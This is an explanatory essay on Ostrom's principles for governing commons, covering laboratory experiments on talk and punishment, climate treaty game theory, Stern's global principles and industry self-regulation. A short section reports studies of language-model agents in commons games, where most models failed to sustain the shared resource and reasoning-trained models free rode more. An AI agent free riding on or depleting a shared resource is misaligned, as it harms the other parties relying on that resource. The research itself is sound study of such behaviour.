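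The 2025 scoping review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* connects the principles to research on what makes individuals cooperate. For example, a boundary also creates a group that people can identify with, and the group's members must know one another well enough to say who belongs. The review concludes that its findings support Ostrom. This makes the mechanisms behind the principles more plausible, but it is a different kind of evidence from a count of which commons lasted.

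Other researchers have applied the principles beyond fisheries and forests. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) compares them with two governance structures for negative commons, in which people share a burden instead of a resource. Two cases can help show whether the principles make sense in a new setting, but not whether following them makes success more likely there.

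### Too many possible causes

The political scientist Arun Agrawal has argued that the available cases are too few to separate the many conditions that might explain success. Besides Ostrom's eight, these include group size, how much members depend on the resource and how close they are to a market. Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where links to towns and markets were stronger, and reefs near markets in Papua New Guinea had probably lost more of their valuable fish.

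Ostrom replied that many of these factors affect whether people organise, whereas her principles concern why an organisation lasts. The distinction is useful but does not fully answer Agrawal, since a new road or market can also break up a commons that has worked for generations. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list is incomplete, but pointed out that adding causes to it does not undo the support for the principles already on it.

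Singleton and Taylor thought the communities in Ostrom's successful cases could set up monitoring, penalties and the other arrangements because their members were vulnerable to one another. If so, the principles could be partly a result of a close community, and a looser group that copied them might benefit much less. None of the counts can rule this out, because nobody assigned the principles to communities at random.

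The evidence therefore supports regularities among institutions that survived. Ostrom doubted that any list of principles could be both necessary and sufficient for such varied resources. She expected a group that met most of the principles to have a better chance of withstanding shocks, and one that met none to fail fairly soon.

### Power inside the community

A few families can decide everything in a village assembly. Researchers such as Jean-Philippe Platteau have described local elites who take most of the benefits and contribute little. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, residents belonged to an assembly with authority over the grazing land, but the assembly did not work as a place to make decisions.

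Ostrom answered that such places do not satisfy the principles. If an elite makes the rules, most users are not taking part, and the benefits will probably not match the contributions. This is reasonable, but it means an observer has to find out who really decides, which can't be learned from a list of formal institutions.

One of Ostrom's own long-lasting cases also fits the third principle poorly. In Alicante, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares of land to vote in the irrigators' general assembly and 3.6 to serve on its executive commission. Because 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare, most were too small to give their owners a vote, yet the system lasted for centuries. Participation by most users may make rules better and fairer, but a commons can apparently survive without it.

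How much this matters depends on how success is defined. In the 2010 review, success meant long-term environmental management, so a forest could qualify even if the poorest villagers had lost their firewood. Baggio and colleagues' stricter test would exclude a commons full of open conflict, but a commons could still pass if the people who had lost out kept quiet.

### Principles used as a blueprint

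Ostrom warned against using the eight principles as a set of instructions for development projects, since an agency that installs the same rules everywhere will soon break the second principle. Morrow and Hull, who studied a donor-created forestry cooperative in Peru, noted that many such projects satisfy the first principle on paper. They proposed adding that users must be able to defend the resource against outsiders.

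Some critics went further and questioned how much formal rules matter. Frances Cleaver found that villagers managing water in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe would rather spend a long time reaching consensus than set up penalties. The village that cooperated best over water also ran savings clubs, shared labour and held frequent, cheerful public gatherings. This is good evidence that strong relationships can partly replace sanctions, though it is less useful to people who don't already have such relationships.

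Oran Young, who studies environmental institutions, preferred to diagnose the particular problem first and then look for arrangements that suit it. Cox and colleagues saw no conflict between the two approaches, because someone making a diagnosis can use the principles to decide where to look. Ostrom came to a similar view and rewrote her list as questions. For example, an adviser would ask a village what penalties it already has, and whether someone who makes a small mistake gets enough warning to do better next time, rather than telling the village to adopt graduated sanctions.

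A checklist of design principles can hide differences in how communities enforce their rules. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties in their rules, but only one applied them strictly. It was also the only one whose forest management succeeded.

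## Experiments on communication, monitoring and punishment

Counts of successful and failed commons don't show whether monitoring and penalties caused the success. Experimenters can test this with small groups in a laboratory. They create a shared resource that pays real money, change one rule at a time and compare how much of the possible yield each group gets. They usually test a theory that starts from the prisoner's dilemma.

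### Repeated play and delayed detection

In the one-shot game, each of two fishing crews earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both cheat. A crew that cheats while the other holds back earns 5. Suppose the crews meet every season, and each holds back until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Let *d* be the weight a crew gives to next season's earnings compared with this season's. It is below 1 if the crew is impatient or thinks the fishery might close. A crew that always holds back earns

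3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A crew that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later season, which comes to

5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Holding back is at least as good if 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and therefore

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose cheating goes unseen for *k* seasons. The cheat collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every season after that, for a total of

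5(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) + *d*^*k*/(1 − *d*).

Comparing this with 3/(1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*^*k*, so the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 0.5. The first calculation is the case where *k* = 1.

| Seasons of undetected cheating | Smallest weight that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Crews with a weight of 0.9 can therefore tolerate a delay of six seasons but not seven. Even if they can't become more patient, detecting cheating sooner would make cooperation easier to sustain. With two crews, the victim would notice its earnings fall at once. Long delays are more likely when many people share a resource whose yield varies anyway, because a poor catch might be bad luck.

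A grim trigger is also needlessly harsh. If the crews punish cheating with two seasons of joint defection and then forgive it, a cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two seasons. That deters cheating if *d* + *d*² ≥ 1, which holds when *d* is at least about 0.62. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* discusses another weakness of harsher threats, which is that they may not be credible if carrying them out leaves the group worse off. After one crew cheats, both would earn more by forgiving than by defecting forever, so the threat does little to deter a crew that expects forgiveness.

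The argument also depends on nobody knowing which season is the last. If the crews know, both cheat in that season, because there is no later one in which the other could retaliate. Restraint in the season before can't change that, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

Real people only partly follow this logic. Ostrom (2005) describes a trust game in which one player, the investor, receives $10 and can send any part of it to an anonymous trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so an investor who expected this would send nothing. In the original experiment, 30 of 32 investors sent money, $5.16 on average. In the first round of a later two-round version, 20 of 23 trustees returned more than they had been sent. Nineteen of the investors who had profited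 trusted their partner again, but only seven of them profited in the second round, which everyone knew was the last.

### The common-pool game

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) examined whether people sharing a resource could keep promises that no outsider enforced. Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could put each token into a safe investment that paid 5 cents or into a shared pool. If the pool held *X* tokens, each paid 23 − *X*/4 cents.

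A token in the pool therefore earned 18 − *X*/4 cents more than a safe one, and the group's surplus was *X* × (18 − *X*/4). The surplus is largest at 36 tokens, where it is 324 cents. But a player with *x* tokens in the pool gains from adding more until

18 − *X*/4 = *x*/4.

If all eight players do the same, *X* = 8*x*, which gives 8 tokens each and 64 in total. The surplus is then 128 cents, about 39% of the maximum. It falls to zero at 72 tokens, and beyond that the players would earn more by not using the pool at all. The game has the same structure as the grazing model, and since the number of rounds is finite, standard theory predicts 64 tokens in every round.

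When the players could not talk, they overused the pool about as much as predicted on average, but hardly anyone chose the predicted 8 tokens. Many put in more tokens after a round in which the pool paid more than 5 cents a token and fewer after a round in which it paid less, so use of the pool rose and fell in waves. Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with similar rules of thumb, and their use of the pool rose and fell in the same way.

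Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives the following average yields for the 25-token game, as a percentage of the best possible surplus.

| What players could do | Yield | Yield after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines set by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
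| Talk once and adopt their own fines | 93% | 90% |

Some figures differ between Ostrom's summaries, but the order of the conditions is the same. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives a yield of −3% without communication and 62% with repeated communication.

In the games with fines, the screen showed how much each player had invested, listing players only by computer number. A player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. A purely selfish player in a finite game would never pay, because everyone shares the benefit of deterring overuse. Yet players fined each other often, and more so when the fee was low. They mostly fined the heaviest users, but a few players who had been fined retaliated against low investors, whom they suspected of having fined them. Fees and fines used up so much money that these groups ended up with 9%, less than groups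 that played without fines.

One discussion beforehand raised the net yield from 9% to 67%. This was probably because players had agreed on how much each should put in, so a fine punished a broken agreement and the player fined knew what the others wanted.

To see whether groups would set up penalties themselves, Ostrom and colleagues brought back experienced players and let them decide whether to impose fines and how large. Four of the six groups adopted fines of 10 cents to $1, and their members broke the agreement in only 4% of decisions. The two groups that declined reached 56% of the best yield and had a defection rate of 42%. The difference is striking, but the comparison is weak because there were only six groups and the more cooperative ones may have been readier to adopt fines.

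Monitoring a real canal takes effort, which the laboratory experiments also left out. Weissing and Ostrom modelled irrigators who could steal water or look out for thieves, and found several equilibria, including some in which monitoring was useless or made matters worse. Ostrom explains that theft stays limited only if monitors gain enough from catching a thief to make watching worthwhile.

### Why unenforceable talk works

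When players had 10 tokens and could talk before every round, the average yield rose from 34% to 99%. They exceeded the agreed amount in only 19 of 368 decisions, although nobody could enforce the agreement. Economists call such promises "cheap talk", and in theory they should change nothing because they leave the payoffs as they were. Yields still averaged about 80% when the group could talk only if its members voluntarily paid for the meeting.

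Understanding the game may be necessary for lasting cooperation, but it isn't enough. Moir tested whether discussion helped only because it let players work out the best strategy, by telling them which joint strategy would earn the group the most. Their use of the pool changed in the next round and then went back to what it had been. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found much the same in a public goods experiment.

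Players also used the discussions to make promises and to scold each other. They saw only the group's total, so they knew that someone had cheated but not who. In one session a player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Such remarks were often enough to bring people who had broken a promise back to the agreed amount. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list further, compatible explanations of why talking helps. It may give players a sense of belonging to a group, help them judge who is cooperative, or create norms.

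These explanations make most sense if many people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to take less as long as enough others do. For them the game is closer to an assurance game, so a discussion that gives them confidence in each other can be enough to get them to cooperate. The standard prediction fails because it is based on the assumption that people care only about the money they earn.

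Behaviour in such experiments has some connection with behaviour outside the laboratory. Fehr and Leibbrandt ran public goods experiments with fishers on a Brazilian lake that was open to all. Those who contributed more in the experiment also used nets with a wider mesh, which let young fish escape.

### When talk stops working

Communication worked less well when players had more tokens. With repeated discussion, they broke agreements in 5% of decisions when they had 10 tokens each and 13% when they had 25. Ostrom attributes this to a stronger temptation to cheat. A single cheat can also do more damage. Suppose eight players agree to put in 4.5 tokens each. If one of them has 10 tokens and puts in all 10, each of the others loses about 15% of their surplus. A cheat with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20, and each of the others then loses about 43%.

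Promises also lose their effect over time. In the 25-token game, players who could talk only once broke their agreements in 25% of later decisions, almost twice the rate among those who talked before every round. Rocco and Warglien repeated the experiment and found that talking by computer raised cooperation less than talking face to face.

Leaving some users out of the discussion did the most damage. Schmitt, Swope and Walker let six of the eight players talk and kept the other two apart. Ostrom reports that groups reached only 6.1% of the best possible yield when the two outsiders could put in as many tokens as they liked. When the experimenters limited each outsider to between 4 and 12 tokens, groups reached 80.4%.

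The outsiders' own tokens explain little of this gap. The two outsiders put in 8.3 tokens each with the limit and 9.9 without it, which adds about 3 tokens in total. The six insiders went from 5.6 tokens each to 9, which adds about 20. With unlimited outsiders, the insiders reached an agreement in fewer than a third of rounds and broke it half the time. They could see only the total, so anyone who cheated could blame the outsiders, and nobody could be sure that keeping a promise was doing any good. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference is very large.

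Inequality alone did less harm. Hackett, Schlager and Walker gave four players 24 tokens each and four players 8. The players had to agree on how much to cut back in total and how to divide the cuts, and talking still brought them close to the results of equal groups. Talking may do less to overcome real differences in wealth. Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran a similar game with more than 200 Colombian villagers, who chose how many months a year to spend gathering wood in a forest. They reached about 58% of the best possible return without talking and 76% with it. Talking helped less in groups with larger differences in wealth and more in groups where most members already had experience with a shared resource.

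Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis then compared communication with an outside rule. Villagers in five groups could talk, while five other groups faced a regulation that set everyone's forest time at the best level for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The regulated villagers took more from the forest than those who could talk, which shows that a correct but weakly enforced rule can do worse than an unenforced agreement. Inspections were rare, as they often are in the countryside, so the result is little evidence about strict enforcement.

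A threat can even reduce cooperation. In Fehr and Rockenbach's version of the trust game, investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned less than the investor asked for. Trustees who faced this threat returned less than those who did not. Fehr and Rockenbach thought the effect was stronger when the threat served to enforce an unfair division.

### Punishing free riders and punishing cooperators

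Most experiments on punishment use a public goods game. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and every token someone contributes pays 0.4 to each of the four. The contributor gets back only 0.4 of each token, so a selfish person keeps everything. But the group receives 1.6 for each token, so if all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 instead of 20.

A person saves 12 tokens by keeping all 20. If the others can pay 1 token to take 3 away from someone, they can cancel that saving by spending 4 between them, but each would still prefer that someone else paid.

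Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had groups play six rounds without punishment and six with it. According to Sigmund (2007), contributions fell when players couldn't punish and rose quickly, to almost 100%, when they could. They rose even when the experimenters formed new groups every round so that no two players met twice. In that version, any improvement in a punished player's behaviour would benefit only strangers, not the punisher. Some people are evidently willing to pay to punish free riders without any prospect of a return, contrary to the usual prediction.

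The early results came from a few rich countries, so nobody knew how general they were. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used the design of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) with 16 groups of participants around the world, more than 1,100 people in all. Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of what people had, according to the journalist Begley in *Human nature the world over not so fast*.

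In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in some this was enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* names Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens as cities where many students paid to penalise people more generous than themselves. Students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich were quick to cooperate. Revenge is one plausible motive for punishing generous players, as in the common-pool game, because a fined free rider can guess that one of them imposed the fine.

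Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. With only 16 groups, we can't tell from this correlation whether weak institutions cause such punishment or something else causes both. Whatever the cause, the same power to fine raised cooperation in one city but not in another, so the rules alone did not determine the result, and peer punishment can't be relied on to work everywhere.

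### A resource that regrows

In the common-pool game, the pool resets every round, so overuse has no lasting effect, but real fish stocks do not recover like this. In 2010, Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues published an experiment with a resource that changed over time, described in the university press release *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Players moved figures around a shared computer grid to collect tokens. New tokens grew only if some were left, as the website Cognition and Culture explains. The six treatments were different arrangements of four-minute periods in which players could talk, fine each other, do both or do neither.

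Players again paid to fine each other, but fines improved the group's results only when players could also talk. In the earlier game, fines alone had at least raised the yield before costs.

The growth of the resource may explain the difference. If a stock doubles every minute up to a limit of 100, players who leave 50 tokens can collect 50 every minute indefinitely. If they leave only 5, the stock needs five minutes to return to 100, which is longer than a whole period of the experiment. Players are fined after they take too much, and by then the damage may have lasted for most of the game. If they can talk beforehand, they can agree when to start collecting and how much to leave.

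### Games played by language models

Researchers now run commons games with language models as the players. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the shared resource in GovSim, an earlier simulation of fishing, grazing and pollution. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models could choose between groups with and without sanctions. Some settled on high cooperation and nearly all joined the groups with sanctions, while cooperation among others collapsed. Models trained to reason at length avoided costly punishment and free rode more. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a shared fishery write laws as computer code, vote on them and live under them. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving was 75% with lawmaking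 and 52.5% without it across eight models, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the fishery could not feed all five agents, lawmaking made no significant difference.

Such games allow comparisons that would be hard to make with people. Rehm replayed votes on the same law for removing a member, changing only when the removal took effect and what voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal came later and the preview showed no effect. This is good evidence that ballot design can change what a group of these agents enacts, but much weaker evidence about villagers, since *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also cites a benchmark in which even the strongest models matched the spread of human behaviour only modestly. The results bear most directly on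 institutions whose members are AI agents, though they may differ between models.

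## Self-governance at large and global scale

The long-lasting commons that Ostrom studied had at most 15,000 users each, and each lay within one country. Billions of people affect the climate, and no authority stands above the states that would have to limit the damage. Ostrom and colleagues admitted in 1999 that these differences meant the successes of villages and irrigation canals gave less reason for confidence in self-governance at global scale.

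More users make rules harder to agree on and harder to enforce. People from different cultures, or from rich and poor countries, also have more trouble finding a shared interest. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a government can demand special privileges before joining. In West Basin, the city of Hawthorne refused to cut its pumping until a court forced it to, but no court can force a state in this way.

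Learning from mistakes is also harder at global scale. Suppose ten villages each manage their own fishery, and each has a 20% chance of choosing rules that destroy it. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten fisheries collapse is about one in ten million, and the villages that fail can copy those that succeed. If they instead shared one ocean fishery under a single set of rules, they would have a 20% chance of destroying the whole fishery. There is only one atmosphere, and carbon dioxide emissions affect the climate for at least a thousand years.

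Stern (2011) noted in *Design principles for global commons* that local and global commons also differ in who bears the harm. Villagers who overgraze a pasture damage their own grazing, which gives them a reason to stop, whereas people who burn coal mostly harm others, many of whom live on other continents or are not yet born. The damage is also an unintended by-product of driving a car or heating a house, so it is easy to overlook.

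Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, named five conditions that make a commons easier to govern: people can easily monitor the resource and its users, circumstances change at a moderate pace, users often meet face to face, they can keep outsiders out with little effort, and they support enforcement. Few settings meet all five conditions, and the global climate meets hardly any.

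Monitoring can also fail well below the global scale. Canadian officials treated the northern cod as a single stock and relied on catch data from offshore boats. Fishers near the coast were catching smaller and smaller cod and doubted the official estimates, but the government kept catch limits high. The stock collapsed, and in 1992 the government banned cod fishing. In Maine, by contrast, lobster fishers' own rules strongly influenced the state's rules, and compliance was very high. Dietz and colleagues thought these rules and the high compliance had probably saved the lobster fishery, although they probably did not explain why catches rose sharply after 1986.

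For larger scales, they recommended several layers of overlapping institutions, a mixture of markets, government rules and community management, and structured discussion among scientists, users and the public. In one such discussion about the Mississippi, government agencies, landowners and environmental groups helped build a computer model of the river and tested it against past records. Most came to trust the model, and they then agreed on how to manage the river. However, they were all under one government, which could put the agreement into effect.

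### Polycentric climate policy

In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom (2009) applied the idea of overlapping authorities to greenhouse gases. More than 180 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but the United States had not, and even the major states that had signed disagreed about how far to cut emissions. Ostrom thought it unreasonable to wait for a better treaty when households, cities and regions could already act.

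Her argument depends on the local benefits of cutting emissions. Insulation lowers a household's heating bill as well as its emissions, and a city that burns less fuel gets cleaner air. The initial cost is often the main obstacle. Berkeley, California, therefore offered to pay for solar panels and similar improvements and let owners repay the money over 20 years through an extra property tax. Owners applied for all of the first $1.5 million within ten minutes of applications opening. On a larger scale, ten American states planned to cut carbon dioxide from power generation by 10% by 2018, and the European Union gave tradable emission allowances to about 10,000 industrial plants.

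Ostrom also expected that people would trust each other more in smaller units, and that places trying different policies would learn from one another. Stern reports some support for the first idea. In the United States, some energy-saving programmes run by community groups or city-owned utilities did better than similar programmes run by larger, more distant organisations.

Global programmes have their own problems. Under the Kyoto Protocol, manufacturers in developing countries could earn credits for not emitting HFC-23, a greenhouse gas associated with refrigerants. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for reductions that should have cost about €100 million, and some manufacturers began producing the gas just to get paid for eliminating it.

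But local action leaves countries with the same incentive to free ride on each other. Suppose a cut in emissions costs a country 25 and benefits every country, including itself, by 10, so the country loses 15. If cleaner air brings it another 20, it comes out 5 ahead and needs no treaty. If cleaner air brings it only 5, it still loses 10 and would rather leave the cut to others, however many of its cities are free to act. A polycentric system can find and spread cuts that pay for themselves locally, but meeting climate scientists' targets may also require many cuts that leave the country making them worse off.

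Ostrom answered, in part, that many people will accept a cost if they trust that most others are doing their share. This held in small experimental groups, but a household can't easily check what millions of strangers are doing.

Local cuts can also move emissions elsewhere, a problem called leakage. If emission costs close a chemical plant in Europe and its customers import the same chemicals, the emissions continue abroad and shipping adds more. Protecting one forest can raise the price of timber and encourage logging in another. Ostrom discussed leakage at length, called free riding a major problem and accepted that global policies were necessary. Her proposal is best understood as a way to make progress before a strong treaty exists. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015) credited her with leading the search for workable policies below the global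 level.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Without a higher authority, a treaty has to give each state a reason to join and stay. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many states will join and stay.

Suppose ten identical countries can each make one cut in pollution, and each cut is worth 10 to every country. Countries first decide whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group. If *k* countries make the cut, each of them gets 10*k* minus the cost of its own cut, and each of the others gets 10*k*.

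If a cut costs 95 and all ten countries sign, each gets 100 − 95 = 5. If one of them leaves, the other nine would get 90 − 95 = −5 by continuing, so they stop cutting. The country that left then gets 0 instead of 5, so no country wants to leave.

If a cut costs only 25 and all ten countries sign, each gets 75. But if one leaves, the other nine still get 90 − 25 = 65 each by continuing, so they carry on, and the country that left gets 90. The others have the same reason to leave, and countries keep leaving until three remain. If one of those three left, the last two would get 20 − 25 = −5 each by continuing and would stop, so all three stay.

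| | A cut costs 95 | A cut costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain if all ten make the cut | 50 | 750 |
| Countries that sign | 10 | 3 |
| Gain per signatory | 5 | 5 |
| Gain per country outside | – | 30 |
| Total gain under the treaty | 50 | 225 |

Every country joins the treaty that gains the world 50, but only three join the one that could gain it 750. The three-country treaty still produces a larger total gain, but it forgoes 70% of what was possible. Barrett concluded that the world's 200 or so sovereign states can all sustain cooperation only when the total gain from it is small.

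Each country would rather free ride. If the ten countries decide in turn and a cut costs 25, the first seven stay out because they know the last three will then have to sign.

If the game is repeated, countries could threaten to stop all cuts for ever after one of them cheats, but that threat is no more credible than it was for the two fishing crews. Barrett therefore considered a milder punishment, in which the offender makes its cut while the others suspend theirs for one round and get 10 each. If a cut costs 95, they would get only 5 each by forgiving the offender at once, so they carry out the punishment. If a cut costs 25, they would get 75 each by forgiving, so the threat deters nobody. As before, the most countries that can sustain cooperation is ten when a cut costs 95 and three when it costs 25.

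This helps with a dispute among scholars of international law and politics. Chayes and Chayes held that states generally comply with the treaties they sign and that sanctions are rarely needed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered that compliance is high because most treaties require little. In the treaty example, every signatory complies, but seven in ten countries may not join. A norm of keeping promises doesn't solve this problem, because no norm obliges a state to make one.

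Real countries can also choose how much to cut. A study published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, applied Barrett's approach to ten countries with this choice. Their combined benefit is 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation. Only three countries sign the treaty, which raises the total to 57,200.

Small groups of states have done much better. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a 1911 treaty between the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) to stop the hunting of fur seals at sea, which had nearly wiped the animals out. The seals bred on Russian and American territory, so those two countries took over the harvest and gave Canada and Japan a share of it. Officials of any member could board another member's ship if they suspected a breach. If the members could not agree on a remedy for a violation,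 any of them could end the treaty. All four would have lost from a return to open hunting, so each had a strong reason to comply.

### The ozone treaty and the climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, looks like an exception to Barrett's result. Nearly every country joined, and revisions in 1990 required members to phase out 20 ozone-depleting substances by the end of the century. Atmospheric concentrations of the main substances had been rising faster than those of carbon dioxide, but their growth slowed by the early 1990s and they then levelled off. By contrast, Dietz and colleagues could find no effect of climate agreements on greenhouse gases by 2003.

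Trade measures are part of the explanation. The treaty restricts members' trade with non-members in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, and in products that contain them. A country that stayed out would lose markets, and a manufacturer could not avoid the ban by moving to a non-member country and exporting back. Members can carry out this threat without resuming their own pollution, which makes it more credible than the punishments in the treaty example. A fund pays developing countries the extra cost of complying.

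The chemicals were also unusually cheap to give up, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for use in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would bring the country benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it benefits of $1,373 billion, so on these figures the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It had already banned CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s.

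FAO concluded that the treaty may have achieved little more than countries would have done separately. The American figures alone do not establish this, since action by other countries was worth a further $2,202 billion to the United States. The conclusion also depends on those countries having had good reasons to act alone. Barrett thought every industrial country did, and that the treaty's real task was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members. The fund and the trade measures were aimed at these problems, so they may have mattered a great deal even if rich countries needed little persuasion.

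Climate negotiators faced a harder task than ozone negotiators had, because fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and replacing them would be much harder than replacing refrigerants. The Kyoto Protocol resembled the ozone treaty in several ways, but Barrett noted that it contained nothing to deter countries from staying out. The ozone treaty's trade measures would be difficult to copy because almost every product takes energy to make. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country, but it lets each government choose its own target. Barrett's theory would lead one to expect this combination of wide membership and weak obligations.

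### Free riding or domestic conflict

Barrett treats each country as a single player with one set of interests. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger (2020) doubted that free riding between countries explains climate policy. They found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty deals with free riders. In their account, the main conflict is within countries, between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose, such as coal companies and their workers. They also pointed out that inaction fits both theories, since a government that does little may be relying on other countries' efforts or giving in to its own coal industry.

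Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that the evidence does not rule out free riding, because theories of collective action do not require governments' policies to depend on what others do. In the FAO example, each country outside the treaty cuts until one more unit would cost it as much as it gains, which happens at 40 units whether the other nine countries cut a great deal or nothing. An observer would see governments making modest cuts and ignoring one another, yet free riding accounts for the whole gap between those 40 units and the 400 each would cut under full cooperation.

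The reply is right about what the evidence can show, but it does not establish that free riding is the main obstacle in practice. Domestic conflict better explains why countries with similar stakes in the climate adopt different policies, or why one country's policy changes after an election. Stern gives the example of the United States, where parts of the coal and oil industries helped generate opposition to climate science in order to block limits on emissions. Free riding explains why even a government without such opposition would probably do too little, since most of the benefit of its cuts goes to foreigners.

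The two explanations call for different remedies. Trade measures against non-members address free riding, while compensation for coal regions addresses domestic opposition. Ostrom's local programmes look more useful if domestic conflict is the larger problem. A scheme like Berkeley's could create a group of building owners and solar installers who want climate policy to continue, although it does not stop other countries from free riding.

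### Stern's revised principles

Michael McGinnis and Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that research on small commons is relevant to international cooperation because the problem has the same structure at both scales. Stern later examined which of Ostrom's eight design principles would still work for a global resource.

| Ostrom's principle | Stern's version | Reason for the change |
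|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Dropped | Nobody can draw a useful boundary around the users of the atmosphere |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Possibly applicable | The planet has too many different conditions, and no global authority can enforce rules |
| Participation by most users | Meaningful participation by the range of interested and affected parties | Users number in the billions, and many who suffer the harm did little to cause it |
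| Monitors accountable to users | Independent monitors accountable to the interested and affected parties | The largest users know most about their own use but have a reason to under-report it |
| Graduated sanctions and cheap dispute resolution | Kept | – |
| Recognition of users' right to make rules, and nested layers | Higher authorities delegate power and supply knowledge and resources | Local users may lack expertise, and some can push their costs onto others |

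Stern gave an example of how rules could still suit the conditions of a global resource. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that a country's total emissions matter more than its emissions in any one year. A limit on total emissions over 40 years would therefore fit the problem better than a target for a single future year.

Part of Ostrom's reasoning about monitoring does not hold at global scale. Irrigators in Valencia could watch each other because a thief's neighbours lost water and wanted to catch him. The biggest emitters of greenhouse gases often lose little from each other's emissions, so they have much less reason to report them. Monitoring also has to cover the whole world, or users can move harmful activities to places where nobody checks. Even then, people can disagree about whether to measure a country's share of the blame by the fuel it burns or by the fuel used to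 make the goods it buys.

Stern was more cautious than Ostrom about government recognition of self-governance. A village that manages its own forest does little harm elsewhere, but a region that sets its own pollution rules may send pollution to its neighbours. He therefore thought higher authorities might have to restrict local freedom in some matters while supporting it in others.

Stern also added four principles: to invest in science, to combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion, to plan for rules to change, and to use several types of institution. Science is needed because nobody can see a change in the composition of the atmosphere the way a herder can see the grass getting thin. When the science is uncertain, users are tempted to act on the most optimistic forecast, and some of the research may come from organisations with a private interest in the results. Stern therefore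 wanted scientists, as well as users and monitors, to be accountable to the people affected.

This list has weaker support than Ostrom's original because, as Stern observed, there are few successful cases of managing global commons to compare. Sanctions are the largest gap. Stern kept them on the list but acknowledged that it is hard to see how to impose them on people in different countries and sometimes in different centuries.

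Stern offered the same principles for the risks of emerging technologies, which he treated as a shared hazard instead of a shared resource. He thought the principles widened the choice of remedies beyond treaties, national regulation and price changes to include non-governmental institutions through which the parties govern themselves.

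## Industries that police themselves

In some industries, companies already set safety or environmental rules for one another. American chemical manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care programme after a disaster in India. American operators of nuclear power stations founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each group was protecting something its members shared, but INPO had much stronger means of making its members comply.

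### Reputation as a commons

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one plant changes what they think of all the others. Like Hardin's herder, a company that neglects maintenance keeps all the money it saves, while its rivals bear part of the loss of public trust.

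Firms share their freedom from regulation in much the same way, because governments often write one set of rules for a whole industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), give the example of toxic waste dumps in the United States. The government could not work out which companies had contributed to them, so it charged every chemical producer a fee for the clean-up.

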